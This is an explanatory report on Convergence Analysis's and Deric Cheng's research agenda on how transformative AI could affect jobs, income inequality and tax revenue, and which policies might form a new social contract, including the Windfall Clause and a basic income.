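# Convergence Analysis's research agenda on the economics of transformative AI and a new social contract

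## What is this agenda, and who produced it?

Convergence Analysis is a think tank that studies how societies should prepare for very capable artificial intelligence. In 2024 and 2025 one of its researchers, Deric Cheng, organised a conference, wrote a series of essays and supervised junior researchers. All of this addressed how people will get an income, stay secure and keep a say in how their society is run if AI can do most of the work they are now paid to do. Cheng moved to the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, in 2025 and has continued the project there. Much of the project involves getting other people to work on the question, and Cheng says his current priority is to "drastically increase the number of researchers" who study the economic transition.

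### The bargain and the terms

Cheng (2025), in *Forging A New AGI Social Contract*, described the present economy as a bargain in which people contribute labour and taxes and get income, security and a stake in the economy in return. An AI that could do the labour would break this bargain. Employers would have less reason to hire people, the income from production would go to whoever owns the AI systems, and workers would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

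For Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, the "social contract" meant that individuals give up certain freedoms and some of their wealth to a government that protects them and keeps order. Cheng uses the term in a more economic sense. In his account, industrialisation drew employers and workers into the contract, and citizens came to expect schooling, basic welfare and some reward for hard work. He also called the bargain "centuries-old". After he posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that slavery, indentured servitude and Ford's violence against union activity hardly amounted to a fair exchange of labour for security. Cheng conceded the point entirely.

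The concession weakens the argument only slightly, because the argument depends only on most people today relying on wages and governments relying on taxing those wages. The second point is easy to show for the United States, where income and payroll taxes supply 84% of federal revenue and corporate taxes 9%, according to *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*.

The most relevant statistic here is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. It can fall while the economy grows. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share drops from 60% to 25%, workers' total income falls from 60 to 50. Cheng's historical precedent is Engels' Pause, the period of the British Industrial Revolution when output per person rose quickly but working-class wages did not.

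The literature uses two terms for the technology. Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) gives a typical definition, describing it as technology that could bring economic change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, but much faster and wider. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what it can do, and Cheng's April 2025 essay describes it as technology that can exceed human performance across virtually all cognitive domains.

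The definitions differ on physical work. An AGI in Cheng's sense could draft a lease and still be unable to repair a boiler. In his essay on jobs, though, Cheng defines TAI as AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive and physical labour, a much higher threshold than Stanford's. A forecast of job losses based on Cheng's definition of TAI does not apply to a world that has AGI but few robots.

The pace of change depends partly on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use after its invention. Cheng reasons that software can reach the whole world quickly and cheaply, while every robot costs money to build, install and maintain. A firm will automate a manual job only once the machine costs less than the worker. A robot that costs the equivalent of $10 an hour would displace someone who earns $25 an hour but not someone who earns $2. Cheng therefore expects manual work, and poorer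 countries with plenty of cheap labour, to change later. He still expects the overall transition to take "years, not decades".

### The organisation behind it

The fullest account of Convergence Analysis is its own *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, which it published in March 2025 partly to raise money. The organisation had nine staff across the UK, the US, Canada and Portugal. Its 2024 budget was $950,000, of which $768,000 went on salaries and associated costs.

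The work fell into three programmes. AI Governance produced policy recommendations, for instance on registries of AI models, and AI Awareness included a popular book and a podcast. AI Clarity did scenario planning, which means working out several plausible futures and what would help in each, rather than relying on a single forecast.

Convergence's work on economics was part of AI Clarity. Convergence described "AGI Economics" as a new field that it wanted to help create by publishing guiding research, coordinating experts and bringing in new researchers. It listed one key output under that heading for 2024, the Threshold 2030 conference. The conference cost $77,000, about 8% of the year's budget, and was funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. The institute gave Convergence another $280,000 that year through a call for proposals on the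 concentration of power. Together, the two grants made up about 45% of the roughly $800,000 Convergence raised in 2024.

By March 2025 the economics work had grown from one event into the AGI Social Contract, which Convergence Analysis called its largest current initiative. Convergence planned an anthology of expert essays on economic policy and a fellowship for junior researchers. It justified the initiative by telling prospective donors that there were "no concrete policy proposals or organizations working on improving economic outcomes" after AGI.

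That was an overstatement, although the field was small. The Centre for the Governance of AI had already published *The Windfall Clause*, a report on AI firms committing in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. By late 2024, the Future of Life Institute, Convergence's funder, was turning a related idea into a separate organisation.

Convergence was short of money by then. It had raised less in 2024 than it had budgeted to spend. It brought in $200,000 in January and February 2025 and planned to spend $875,000 that year. At that rate of spending, its money would last until June. It asked for $440,000 to get through the year and another $440,000 for a six-month reserve.

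It is unclear whether Convergence raised those sums or what became of the organisation as a whole, but the people on its economics project moved elsewhere. Justin Bullock, who had worked on the project with Cheng, was already listed under ARI in the anthology's April 2025 contributor list. Cheng went to the Windfall Trust, and the anthology and its newsletter now come out under the Trust's name.

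### Cheng's route and the order of the works

Cheng worked in engineering and then AI governance before he turned to economics. From 2015 to 2018 he built prototypes at Google's Interaction Lab, including software for a successor to the Google Glass headset, and worked on real-time translation for the company's earbuds. He was then the fifth software engineer at Alchemy, which makes infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain. At Convergence he became AI Governance Lead and spent the spring of 2024 reviewing existing AI regulation on topics including safety evaluations, model registries, cybersecurity and disclosure. With Elliot McKernon he also wrote a comparison of AI regulation in the US, China and the EU, which was Convergence's most-read publication of 2024. That August he and Corin Katzke described how the US government might take partial control of AI laboratories without formally nationalising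 them. He mentions no training in economics in his career summary, which helps to explain why he has relied so heavily on convening economists.

The economic writing begins with *What you really mean when you claim to support “UBI for job automation”*, which Cheng posted on 14 May 2024. The post discusses what a universal basic income, a regular payment of the same size to everyone, would have to involve as an answer to automation. Cheng said in an author's note that the post was unaffiliated with Convergence and that the opinions were solely his own, so its proposals are evidence of his views in 2024 and not of the think tank's position.

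Threshold 2030 followed on 30 and 31 October 2024, in Boston. Convergence hosted it with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and had economists, policy experts and forecasters work through three scenarios of AI progress. Convergence Analysis' *Conference Report* came out on 24 February 2025, with 80 pages of analysis and more than 100 pages of the participants' own raw writing. Cheng, Bullock, Elliot McKernon and Metaculus's chief executive, Deger Turan, were among its authors. (The organisation gives the attendance as 30 in the report and as 25 in its impact review.)

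Three more pieces came in 2025:

- On 18 March, *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* sorted the jobs that might stay in human hands even under TAI. Like the conference report, it was a Convergence publication and appeared on the organisation's own site.
- On 10 April, *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* opened the anthology and set out a list of research questions. It appeared on a separate newsletter for the project, a month after Convergence had claimed the initiative as its largest.
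- On 19 October, *A Plausible AI Economic Scenario* sketched one course the economy might take. Cheng posted it to the forum under his name alone, with no link to an organisation's site, so it is safest to read it as his own view.

### The fellows

The essays were meant to accompany a larger body of research by other people. Cheng says he guided thirty fellows in economic policy research. The fellows came from at least two programmes.

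One was the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs people early in their research careers with experienced mentors for about three months. For its demo day on 11 May 2025, SPAR (2025) listed more than 40 projects, most of them with one to five participants. Cheng and Bullock's project, "Overview of Systemic Economic Risks from TAI Systems", had 17 participants. Cheng and Bullock also mentored five people on government control of AI laboratories.

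The second programme was a part-time fellowship from the Future Impact Group (FIG). According to *AI Policy*, FIG's call for its spring 2025 round, Cheng's fellows were to study which economic policies governments should adopt during the transition. Each was to spend roughly twelve weeks on one concrete policy and publish a paper evaluating it. FIG's list does not include the names of the fellows who joined, but if Cheng's total is right and 17 came through the SPAR project, about 13 came from FIG or elsewhere.

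Applicants read that the papers would form the first collection of deep research on how governments should respond, and that it would "immediately become the seminal work" in the field. The same page also advertises economics projects under Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind, which slightly weakens the claim that the field was empty.

So far, no published paper can be traced with confidence to either fellowship, so there are no findings from the thirty fellows to weigh. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025), a working paper from December 2025, is the nearest candidate. It warns that AI's current course could leave billions of people, especially in poorer countries, without meaningful access to it. Two of its 19 authors, Liam Epstein and Marjia Siddik, share names with people Cheng mentored at SPAR, and Anna Yelizarova of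 the Windfall Trust is also an author. But nothing in the paper's description ties it to the fellowship, and Siddik's SPAR project was the one on control of laboratories. Some of the fellows' work may have gone into internal drafts or into later publications without credit. Until it appears, the fellowship counts as training and recruitment, and the case for the agenda rests on the conference and the essays.

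### The Windfall Trust

The organisation that took over the project began with a more specific plan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the plan started from a gap in the Windfall Clause. The clause would bind AI companies to give money away once their profits passed a very high threshold, for example 1% of world output for a single firm, or more than a trillion dollars a year. It left open who should receive the money and how.

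The Future of Life Institute proposed a global fund in which everyone on earth would hold a share. The fund would first pay the most economically vulnerable and build up towards a minimum income for all. Yelizarova led the initiative at the institute, which was spinning it out as a separate nonprofit in late 2024.

The Trust has since widened its remit. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast page from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduces Brown as the Trust's founder and chief executive and describes the Trust as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for AI's economic effects. The global fund remains one idea among many. Yelizarova argues for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*, which is part of Cheng's anthology.

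In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the Windfall Trust says its core mission is to make sure that AI's economic benefits are broadly shared and not captured by a small number of actors. The Atlas is a structured collection of policy proposals. It is the closest public equivalent to the compendium that Cheng wanted from his fellows, though the Trust does not credit the fellows in its announcement.

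According to IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a biography of the chief executive, the Windfall Trust's work centres on labour displacement, the concentration of wealth and market power, and the erosion of the tax base. Cheng's April 2025 essay lists similar dangers. As Director of Research, he has since extended the argument to poorer countries in a December 2025 article for AI Frontiers on how automation could remove the path by which emerging economies have grown. He also helped start the AI Economics Brief, a fortnightly digest of economic research that had reached its fourteenth issue at the Trust by 2026.

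The scenario method has carried over too. On 29 and 30 July 2026, the Trust and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose staff had also attended Threshold 2030, brought 46 people from AI laboratories, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington. The participants mapped two very different AI futures and worked backwards to identify what would be worth doing in 2026 under either, according to the Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*.

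## What did its studies conclude about jobs and the economy?

At Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024, economists, AI policy experts and forecasters spent much of their time working out what the economy might look like in 2030 under three fixed assumptions about how fast AI would improve. The organisers asked them to set aside their own views on the pace of progress. The attendees came from universities such as MIT and Stanford, from the UN and the OECD, and from the AI developers OpenAI, Google and DeepMind.

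### Scenarios and forecasts at Threshold 2030

In the mildest scenario, the AI of 2030 is a better version of the 2024 chatbot and still needs a person to direct it. In the middle one, AI beats people at 95% of well-scoped tasks, those with a clear goal and clear limits. It is still worse than people at combining tasks, handling several responsibilities and communicating, so it needs oversight. In the strongest scenario, AI outperforms humans at all cognitive labour and can step into nearly any job. The claim about jobs goes further than the claim about cognitive labour, because AI would also need robots to do physical work such as mending a roof.

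On the first day the attendees, each working alone, wrote over 100 pages about these worlds. Under the mildest scenario, they described modest unemployment and lower wages in creative work. Under the strongest, according to Convergence Analysis, they described unemployment of up to 40%, with governments paying a basic income. They expected transport and technology-heavy industries to automate quickly, but thought that in skilled physical work and high-prestige jobs, AI would assist people more often than replace them.

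The 40% unemployment figure describes a hypothetical scenario with no assigned probability. Reaching it would take a very large change in the labor market. Unemployment holds steady when as many people lose jobs each month as find them. The ratio of unemployed to employed people then equals the rate at which workers lose jobs divided by the rate at which the unemployed find them. This ratio is about 0.05 at 5% unemployment and 0.67 at 40%, which is nearly thirteen times as high. If the unemployed kept finding jobs at the same rate, the rate of job loss would have to rise by that factor, but a collapse in hiring could account for much of the change.

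On the second day, five groups drew causal diagrams, with arrows running from measurable variables, through intermediate ones, to an economic outcome. One group chose inequality as its outcome and measured it with the Palma ratio, the income share of the richest 10% divided by that of the poorest 40%.

The group considered labour factors, such as whether workers have access to AI and can move between jobs, and capital factors, such as the cost of putting AI to work and the behaviour of stock markets. It also considered how easily AI can substitute for people. It then applied the model to transport. If a self-driving car becomes cheaper to run than a car with a driver, the fleet owner switches, and the driver's wages drop out of the income of the bottom 40%. Some of that money pays for robot maintenance, some may reach passengers as lower fares, and the rest goes to the fleet's owners. If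 a few firms come to own most of the cars, they face less competition and can keep more of the money. Moving 5% of national income from the bottom group to the top would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 2.3.

The Palma ratio is a rather poor measure of AI's effect on inequality, though, because it leaves out the half of the population between the two groups, which includes many office workers. If the same 5% came from this middle half, the ratio would rise only to 1.75.

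The other groups modelled productivity, the spread of AI, quality of life and the GDP of developing countries. The group on developing countries expected them to supply energy and raw materials for AI but to lose some demand for their current exports. It used India as its test case, looking at services, industry and farming. It thought that AI might disrupt outsourcing there, but that the country's many technical workers could help other sectors adopt AI and become more productive.

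The conference's forecasts for 2030 seem inconsistent with the rest of the event. Attendees predicted 9% fewer programmers than in 2024, 6% more physicians, a stable labour share and a rise of $2.56 in global median daily income, roughly in line with the existing trend. They also predicted a 2% increase in global unemployment. The rate was about 5% in 2024, so this could mean a rise to 5.1% or, if they meant percentage points, to 7%.

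This rise is more likely to be in percentage points. Convergence Analysis called it "moderate" but called the 6% increase in physicians "slight", which would be odd if both were relative changes. The conference also produced a public forecasting question, Metaculus' *What will the total world unemployment rate be in 2030?* (2024), on which 24 forecasters put the rate at 6.44%.

The forecasts don't strictly contradict the 40%, because the attendees based them on their own expectations about AI rather than on any of the three scenarios. Someone who expects 5% unemployment without the strongest scenario and 40% with it, and who gives that scenario a 6% chance, would have an average expectation of about 7%. If they reported their median instead, they could give the scenario a 30% chance without changing the forecast much. Convergence Analysis attributed the mild forecasts to slow adoption and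 listed this among its main conclusions, along with the scarcity of research on concrete policies.

Slow adoption was also the main theme of a debate on labour's share of income. Attendees who expected the share to fall argued that AI was moving from complementing workers to replacing them, starting with call centres and content creation. Their opponents argued that big effects would take longer than five years, that AI would make workers more productive, and that cheaper goods would make wages go further. The labour share could still fall, however, even if wages bought more. Attendees converged on expecting little change by 2030, partly because they thought the share had stayed flat through earlier upheavals such as the arrival of the internet. But labour's share of US income has drifted down since about 2000, which weakens that precedent.

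### What economists expect if AI moves fast

Threshold 2030 left open what economists would forecast for the job market if told to assume very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists on that question between October 2025 and February 2026. It also surveyed AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and the general public.

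In the survey's rapid scenario, AI in 2030 outperforms all software engineers and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario in which AI can complete five-day coding tasks and run a research laboratory semi-autonomously.

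If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. AI would cause about half of the fall, or ten million lost jobs. The economists forecast unemployment of only 6%. If that rate also held in 2050, about 52 in every 100 adults would have a job, compared with about 60 today. With 40% unemployment and today's participation, about 38 would.

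Doubts about AI's capabilities probably don't explain all of the calm forecasts in Boston. Even when economists assume extremely capable AI, including the robots that the Boston scenarios left vague, most predict a smaller but recognisable labour market. In their written reasons, they pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. But none of those earlier technologies could do most cognitive work, so they may be a poor guide to AI's effects. The economists were also far from certain, and their 80% credible interval for labour force participation ran from 45.5% to 61%.

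They expected a bigger change in who owns the wealth. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the rapid scenario, the median forecast was for the richest tenth of Americans to hold 75% of national wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050. Their share was last that high in 1939.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model of an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. Unemployment in the model depends on how fast AI displaces people compared with how fast they find new work. In the mildest of the three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a point to unemployment.

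At a Washington workshop in 2026, the Windfall Trust gave a harsher scenario to over 40 people from economics, technology and public policy. According to its *Brief #13*, they had to imagine a 2030 in which growth has nearly doubled but underemployment has jumped from 8% to 14%, with graduates affected too. Underemployment usually includes the unemployed, part-timers who want full-time work, and people who have given up looking. In a US labour force of about 170 million, a six-point rise is about ten million people.

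The participants predicted more unrest and lower fertility, and thought retraining would not be enough. But the Trust supplied the 14% as a premise, so the exercise is evidence only of how informed people think society would react. The later workshop with the Partnership on AI has the same limitation. In its "slow" scenario, people worked fewer hours than they wanted, and in its "fast" scenario, jobs disappeared faster than new ones appeared. The Partnership on AI stressed that neither was a prediction, though many participants worried that the remedies they had discussed were too small for the fast scenario.

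### The jobs that might stay human

In his March 2025 taxonomy of jobs, Cheng skipped the transition and considered a rich country such as the US after TAI has spread almost everywhere. He argued against the view that labour's share would fall to zero, and against the view that mass displacement is not much of a worry because AI will mainly assist workers. He described the essay as a light thought exercise, and its numbers are guesses.

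| Kind of work | Examples | Why people might keep it | Cheng's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling AI systems what to build | Software developers, project managers, marketing strategists | They learn what colleagues and customers want, often in person, and turn it into instructions | 40–80% fewer people per system |
| Personal services that can move online | Therapists, tutors, travel agents | Some customers will pay extra for an excellent human | AI handles 80–90% of therapy requests, at a fifth to a fiftieth of the price |
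| Personal services in person | Nannies, primary school teachers, hospice carers | Robots are expensive, and people distrust them in these roles | Little automation until robots become cheap |
| Decisions that carry authority | Judges, legislators, military commanders | Law, ethics and distrust of AI | Fairly steady demand, with slow automation |
| Authentic creative work | Singers, actors, memoirists | Audiences value a real person's experience | AI makes 95–99% of content, but humans keep an outsized share of attention and revenue |
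| Niche crafts | Violin makers, custom tailors, restorers | The market is too small to repay the cost of a specialised robot | No estimate |
| Varied physical work | Plumbers, firefighters, surgeons, janitors | People are cheaper and more adaptable than robots | Decades to automate worldwide |

Only some of these protections are consistent with Cheng's own definition of TAI, under which it is better than people at every kind of work. He suggests that an AI programmer might be unable to deal with a human chief executive and that robots would be poor at conveying empathy, but both are skills that TAI would have by definition. Protections based on preference, law and cost are consistent with the definition. A defendant may want a human judge however good the machine is, and a violin maker's trade may never be worth automating.

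Jobs that are now too expensive to automate may not stay that way. Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia of MIT modelled an economy in which doing a task generates data that helps to automate it. According to the Windfall Trust's summary, the tasks that AI can't yet do become bottlenecks, which protects wages for those tasks for a while but also draws more activity into them. That activity produces the data that eventually automates them. The argument holds only if firms can capture what workers do in a usable form, which is easier with a programmer than with a plumber.

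The 40–80% range for software refers to the reduction in people needed per system, not to total job losses. Cheng says that cheaper systems should lead to more systems. If each one needs 40% fewer people, total employment holds steady when the number of systems grows by two thirds (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). If each needs 80% fewer, the number has to grow to five times its present level. The Boston forecast of 9% fewer programmers would fit the low end of Cheng's range if the number of systems grew by about half, and the high end if it grew to about four and a half times its present level.

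Whether demand can grow that much depends on buyers. If wages were the only cost of software and firms passed every saving on to customers, programmers as a group would keep their jobs as long as customers kept spending the same total amount on software. As more of each dollar goes to computing or profit, total spending has to grow to support the same number of programmers.

Evidence from 2026 supports Cheng's prediction of who would lose out better than it supports his numbers. Rembrand Koning of Harvard and Hyunjin Kim of INSEAD studied AI-native startups in the Y Combinator programme and found that their workforces were 25% smaller, with fewer managers and entry-level staff. Cheng predicted the shortage of junior roles, but the overall reduction is well short of his 40%, although it covers whole companies, not just programming teams. Anthropic found that success with its coding tool Claude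 Code depends more on knowledge of the subject than on coding expertise. This fits the idea that people will mainly supply the intent, but fits less well with Cheng's belief that they will need a deep understanding of how the software is built.

In contrast, the same Windfall Trust digest reports that Ramp and Revelio Labs found that firms adopting AI increase their employment, including of juniors. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so the finding doesn't establish that AI caused the hiring. Still, it is some evidence against the view that adopting AI leads directly to a smaller staff.

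### A few firms with few workers

Jobs that resist automation can still pay badly. *A Plausible AI Economic Scenario*, a draft Cheng posted in October 2025, describes office workers moving into service and manual jobs and pushing down wages there.

In this scenario, four to six technology giants dominate the most advanced AI, and other companies build specialised services on top of it. Perhaps 10 to 20 "superstar firms" drive most new growth in each major region, with one to three in each sector, and they need few employees. An AI software firm might take in billions with a couple of hundred people, and a transport company might need thousands of technicians where millions of drivers worked before. The economy grows quickly, but most of the gains go to owners and a small group of specialists. Cheng calls the result a second Engels' Pause and says the economy would not collapse.

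Cheng expects competition to make powerful AI almost free, so that everyone has access to a superintelligence, but he still expects profits to concentrate in large firms. This is the difficult step in his argument, because one would expect small rivals to use the AI to undercut large firms and pass the gains to customers. He answers that having the AI won't be enough. Anyone can run a drop-shipping business today, yet nearly all online shopping goes through large portals like Amazon, because they are cheaper and operate at scale. His answer is fairly convincing for transport or healthcare, which need vehicles, hospitals and permits, but less so for design or software, where a small team with free AI might compete quite well.

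Cheng gives no probabilities. He argues that automation destroys jobs in bursts, because firms keep surplus workers while business is good, and that up to 90% of the losses come within a year of a recession's start. If AI follows this pattern, employment could look healthy until the next downturn, which makes this part of the scenario hard to refute while the economy is growing.

### The American job market in 2026

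White-collar employment in the US has weakened without a recession. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the shortfall came from workers firms never hired, not from layoffs.

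This is what one would expect if AI were replacing office work, but it doesn't yet prove displacement. The researchers warned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may also have contributed, and the timing partly supports those explanations. The main white-collar sectors began losing jobs in late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026). ChatGPT came out that November, and few firms can have reorganised around it within weeks.

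Entry-level job adverts are somewhat better evidence, because they allow a comparison between industries. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the wider economy hardly changed. A general slowdown would have affected both, so it would not explain the difference, but a slowdown concentrated in technology firms, many of which had over-hired, could.

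*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and used records of how people use Claude to identify those most exposed to AI. It found that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations declined by 6.7% after 2023, but it found no detectable effect on employment. Service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most, while top earners showed no significant effect. This pattern is hard to reconcile with AI mainly eliminating office jobs. The method assumes that exposed and unexposed occupations would have followed parallel trends without AI. Low-paid workers got unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and if the exposed occupations had gained more than others, the end of those raises could look like an effect of AI.

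Employers attributed about 40% of layoffs in May 2026 to AI, compared with 4.5% across 2025, according to the Windfall Trust. However, firms may blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor, and total payrolls grew that month. Economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* were split on whether AI is already reducing employment. Jason Furman judged the overall effect "small to zero", while David Autor expected effects within five to ten years.

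A fall in labour's share of income would not settle the question either. The US share was already declining before generative AI, and the share can fall without anyone losing a job. If total wages stay at 60 while profits from chips and data centres lift national income from 100 to 110, labour's share falls from 60% to about 55%.

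## What would a new social contract contain, and do the numbers work?

If AI ends the exchange of labour for income, the harm would go beyond lost jobs. In *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, Cheng argued that governments would lose revenue as wages shrank, and that some former office workers would end up in manual or gig work. Ambitious people from poor families would lose a way to improve their position, because employers would no longer pay much for intelligence.

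This argument depends on displaced workers staying displaced. Cheng expects this because people mostly move within clusters of related jobs, so a construction worker rarely becomes a programmer. A translator can become an editor if AI takes over only translation, but has no similar job left to move to if AI takes over translation, editing and copywriting within a couple of years.

Cheng also wrote that studies from Oxford and the IMF estimate that 30% to 47% of jobs could be "directly replaceable" by AI, but the studies didn't measure that. The 47% comes from a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who classed that share of American jobs as at high risk of automation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to about 700. The legal scholar Ewan McGaughey pointed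 out on the LSE business blog in 2018 that the only timeframe they gave was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". He parodied the method by labelling 25 occupations from *The Canterbury Tales*, and found that 46% of them had disappeared in 631 years.

The 30% probably comes from the IMF's 2024 estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. The IMF expected about half of those workers to become more productive, which leaves 30% who might face lower demand. Neither study predicts how many people will lose their jobs. Exposure means only that AI could do or help with much of a job, so a radiologist can be highly exposed and still end up reading more scans. Both studies are also old by the standards of AI, and the share of jobs that AI could do may now be well above 47%.

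### How much revenue is at stake

Cheng's tax figures are better supported. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) also put income and payroll taxes at 84% of federal revenue in 2024.

Income and payroll taxes supply 84% of the government's revenue, so if receipts from them fell by a fifth, it would lose 16.8% of its revenue (0.2 × 84%). To fill the gap, corporate tax receipts would have to nearly triple, from 9% to 25.8% of the old total.

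This somewhat overstates the danger, because income tax also falls on income from capital. Americans paid $2.6 trillion in individual income tax in 2025 (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*). About $271 billion came from long-term capital gains and qualified dividends, according to a Tax Policy Center estimate cited in *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*. People also pay income tax on interest, rent and the profits of businesses they own directly. A better estimate of labour's contribution is about two thirds of federal revenue (American Public Media, 2026, *Marketplace launches “Robots Ate My Taxes”*). On that estimate, a 20% fall costs the government 13% of its revenue, and corporate receipts would have to grow about two and a half times.

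Some of the gap might close without any change in the law. If a few companies own the AI and can charge monopoly prices, most of the wages that employers stop paying become profit. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour, so a dollar that moves from wages to profits yields about half as much tax. Tax on those profits would therefore restore about half of the lost 13%.

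If competition instead pushes the price of AI down to what it costs to run, customers get the savings and there is little extra profit to tax. Prices might then fall across the economy, and tax receipts with them. Because high earners pay a disproportionate share of income tax, losing well-paid office jobs would also cost the government more than losing the same number of low-paid ones.

Growth could matter more than all of this. In the earlier example, national income doubles from 100 to 200 while wages fall from 60 to 50. If the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, its revenue rises from 24 to 37.5, even though that revenue falls from 24% to about 19% of national income. The "collapse of the tax base" that Cheng warns about therefore requires AI to displace workers without much growth, or profits to end up where the government can't tax them.

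Further ahead, governments may have to change what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the transition into two stages. In the first, AI erodes revenue from wage taxes, and governments can rely more on consumption taxes. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of it themselves, for instance to build more data centres. Human consumption becomes a small part of the economy, leaving capital as the main thing to tax. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on AGI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4% a year. A higher rate would give people more to spend now but leave less capital to grow for later.

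### The policies on the list

In the April essay, Cheng called for an overhaul of taxes and safety nets, a new relationship between technology companies and governments, and a rethink of economic justice in a world where owning capital matters far more than working, but he offered no finished policies. He mentioned a research agenda of a few dozen theoretical and practical questions, but left the questions to a separate document and gave only its outline of open problems, existing work on them, and gaps.

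The anthology was supposed to fill in the details. Cheng listed five example topics and 14 contributors, including Anton Korinek and the philosopher Seth Lazar. He planned to publish a new essay roughly every two weeks.

One was a revision of the global minimum tax, which the OECD negotiated to stop multinationals from shifting profits to tax havens. The tax sets a floor of 15%. If an AI company books $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, other countries can collect the missing 10%, or $1 billion. This suits AI well, because a company can sell software everywhere while a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the rights to it. But 15% is far below the tax rates on labour, so the floor would have to rise a lot to replace wage taxes. A Convergence fellow, commenting on AI and taxation in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, considered the minimum tax promising but saw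 an obstacle in the withdrawal from the agreement of the US, home to most of the largest AI companies.

Another essay would update the Windfall Clause, the profit-sharing pledge for AI companies. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where the clause originated, argued that signing it would improve a company's relations with its employees, customers and governments. Cheng wanted a version that takes account of geopolitical tension and of advanced AI becoming a commodity. The second is a serious difficulty because, if competitors can match any model within months, no developer's profits may ever reach the clause's threshold, however much AI transforms the economy. The gains would go to the users of AI, who are not bound by the clause. Yelizarova's anthology essay on a global dividend addresses how such money could reach people.

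Cheng also proposed "Automation Adjustment Assistance", modelled on a US programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Workers displaced by AI would get unemployment benefits, retraining and health insurance. The trade programme required evidence that imports or offshoring had caused the layoffs, and it stopped certifying new groups of workers in 2022. Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be harder, since a firm can adopt AI, lose customers and reorganise in the same year. Cheng's programme would also miss people whom firms never hired, who account for most of the white-collar shortfall in the American figures for 2026.

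The last two topics are liability and economic rights for AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf. If an agent signs a bad contract or orders the wrong goods, the law has to decide whether the developer, the firm using it or the customer pays. Cheng suggested settling this through contracts or insurance. He also listed arguments for giving agents limited economic rights, much as a corporation can own property and be sued. These rights might help injured parties recover money, because an agent with its own assets could pay damages. They could also make the tax problem worse, because owning property would make it easier for AI systems to absorb more and more of the economy's resources, as they do in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage.

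### Basic income or a negative income tax

Cheng had already analyzed one policy quantitatively in *What you really mean when you claim to support “UBI”* (May 2024). He concluded that Americans who want a universal basic income (UBI) as a safety net should prefer a negative income tax (NIT), which pays people below an income threshold and pays them less as they earn more.

Cheng started from Andrew Yang's proposal for a basic income of $12,000 a year. Paying that to 330 million people would cost $3.96 trillion. Cheng compared this with a federal budget of $6.1 trillion and wrote that the budget would grow by about 40%, but the correct figure is 65%. The mistake may have come from the fact that the basic income would make up about 40% of the enlarged budget. Yang's version was for adults only and would cost roughly $3.1 trillion.

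Cutting welfare wouldn't cover the cost. Cheng put income support such as food stamps and unemployment benefits at $450 billion, and Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security at $2.75 trillion. Ending these programs would also move money from poor, sick and old people to everyone else. So he considered a 30% rise in income taxes, using California as an example, and calculated that people earning less than about $125,000 would be better off.

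But he didn't check whether the rise would pay for the policy. By his own figures, income and payroll taxes bring in about $3.8 trillion, so a 30% rise yields only $1.1 trillion. To pay for the policy, those taxes would have to slightly more than double, and by his method, people with incomes above about $55,000 would then lose money.

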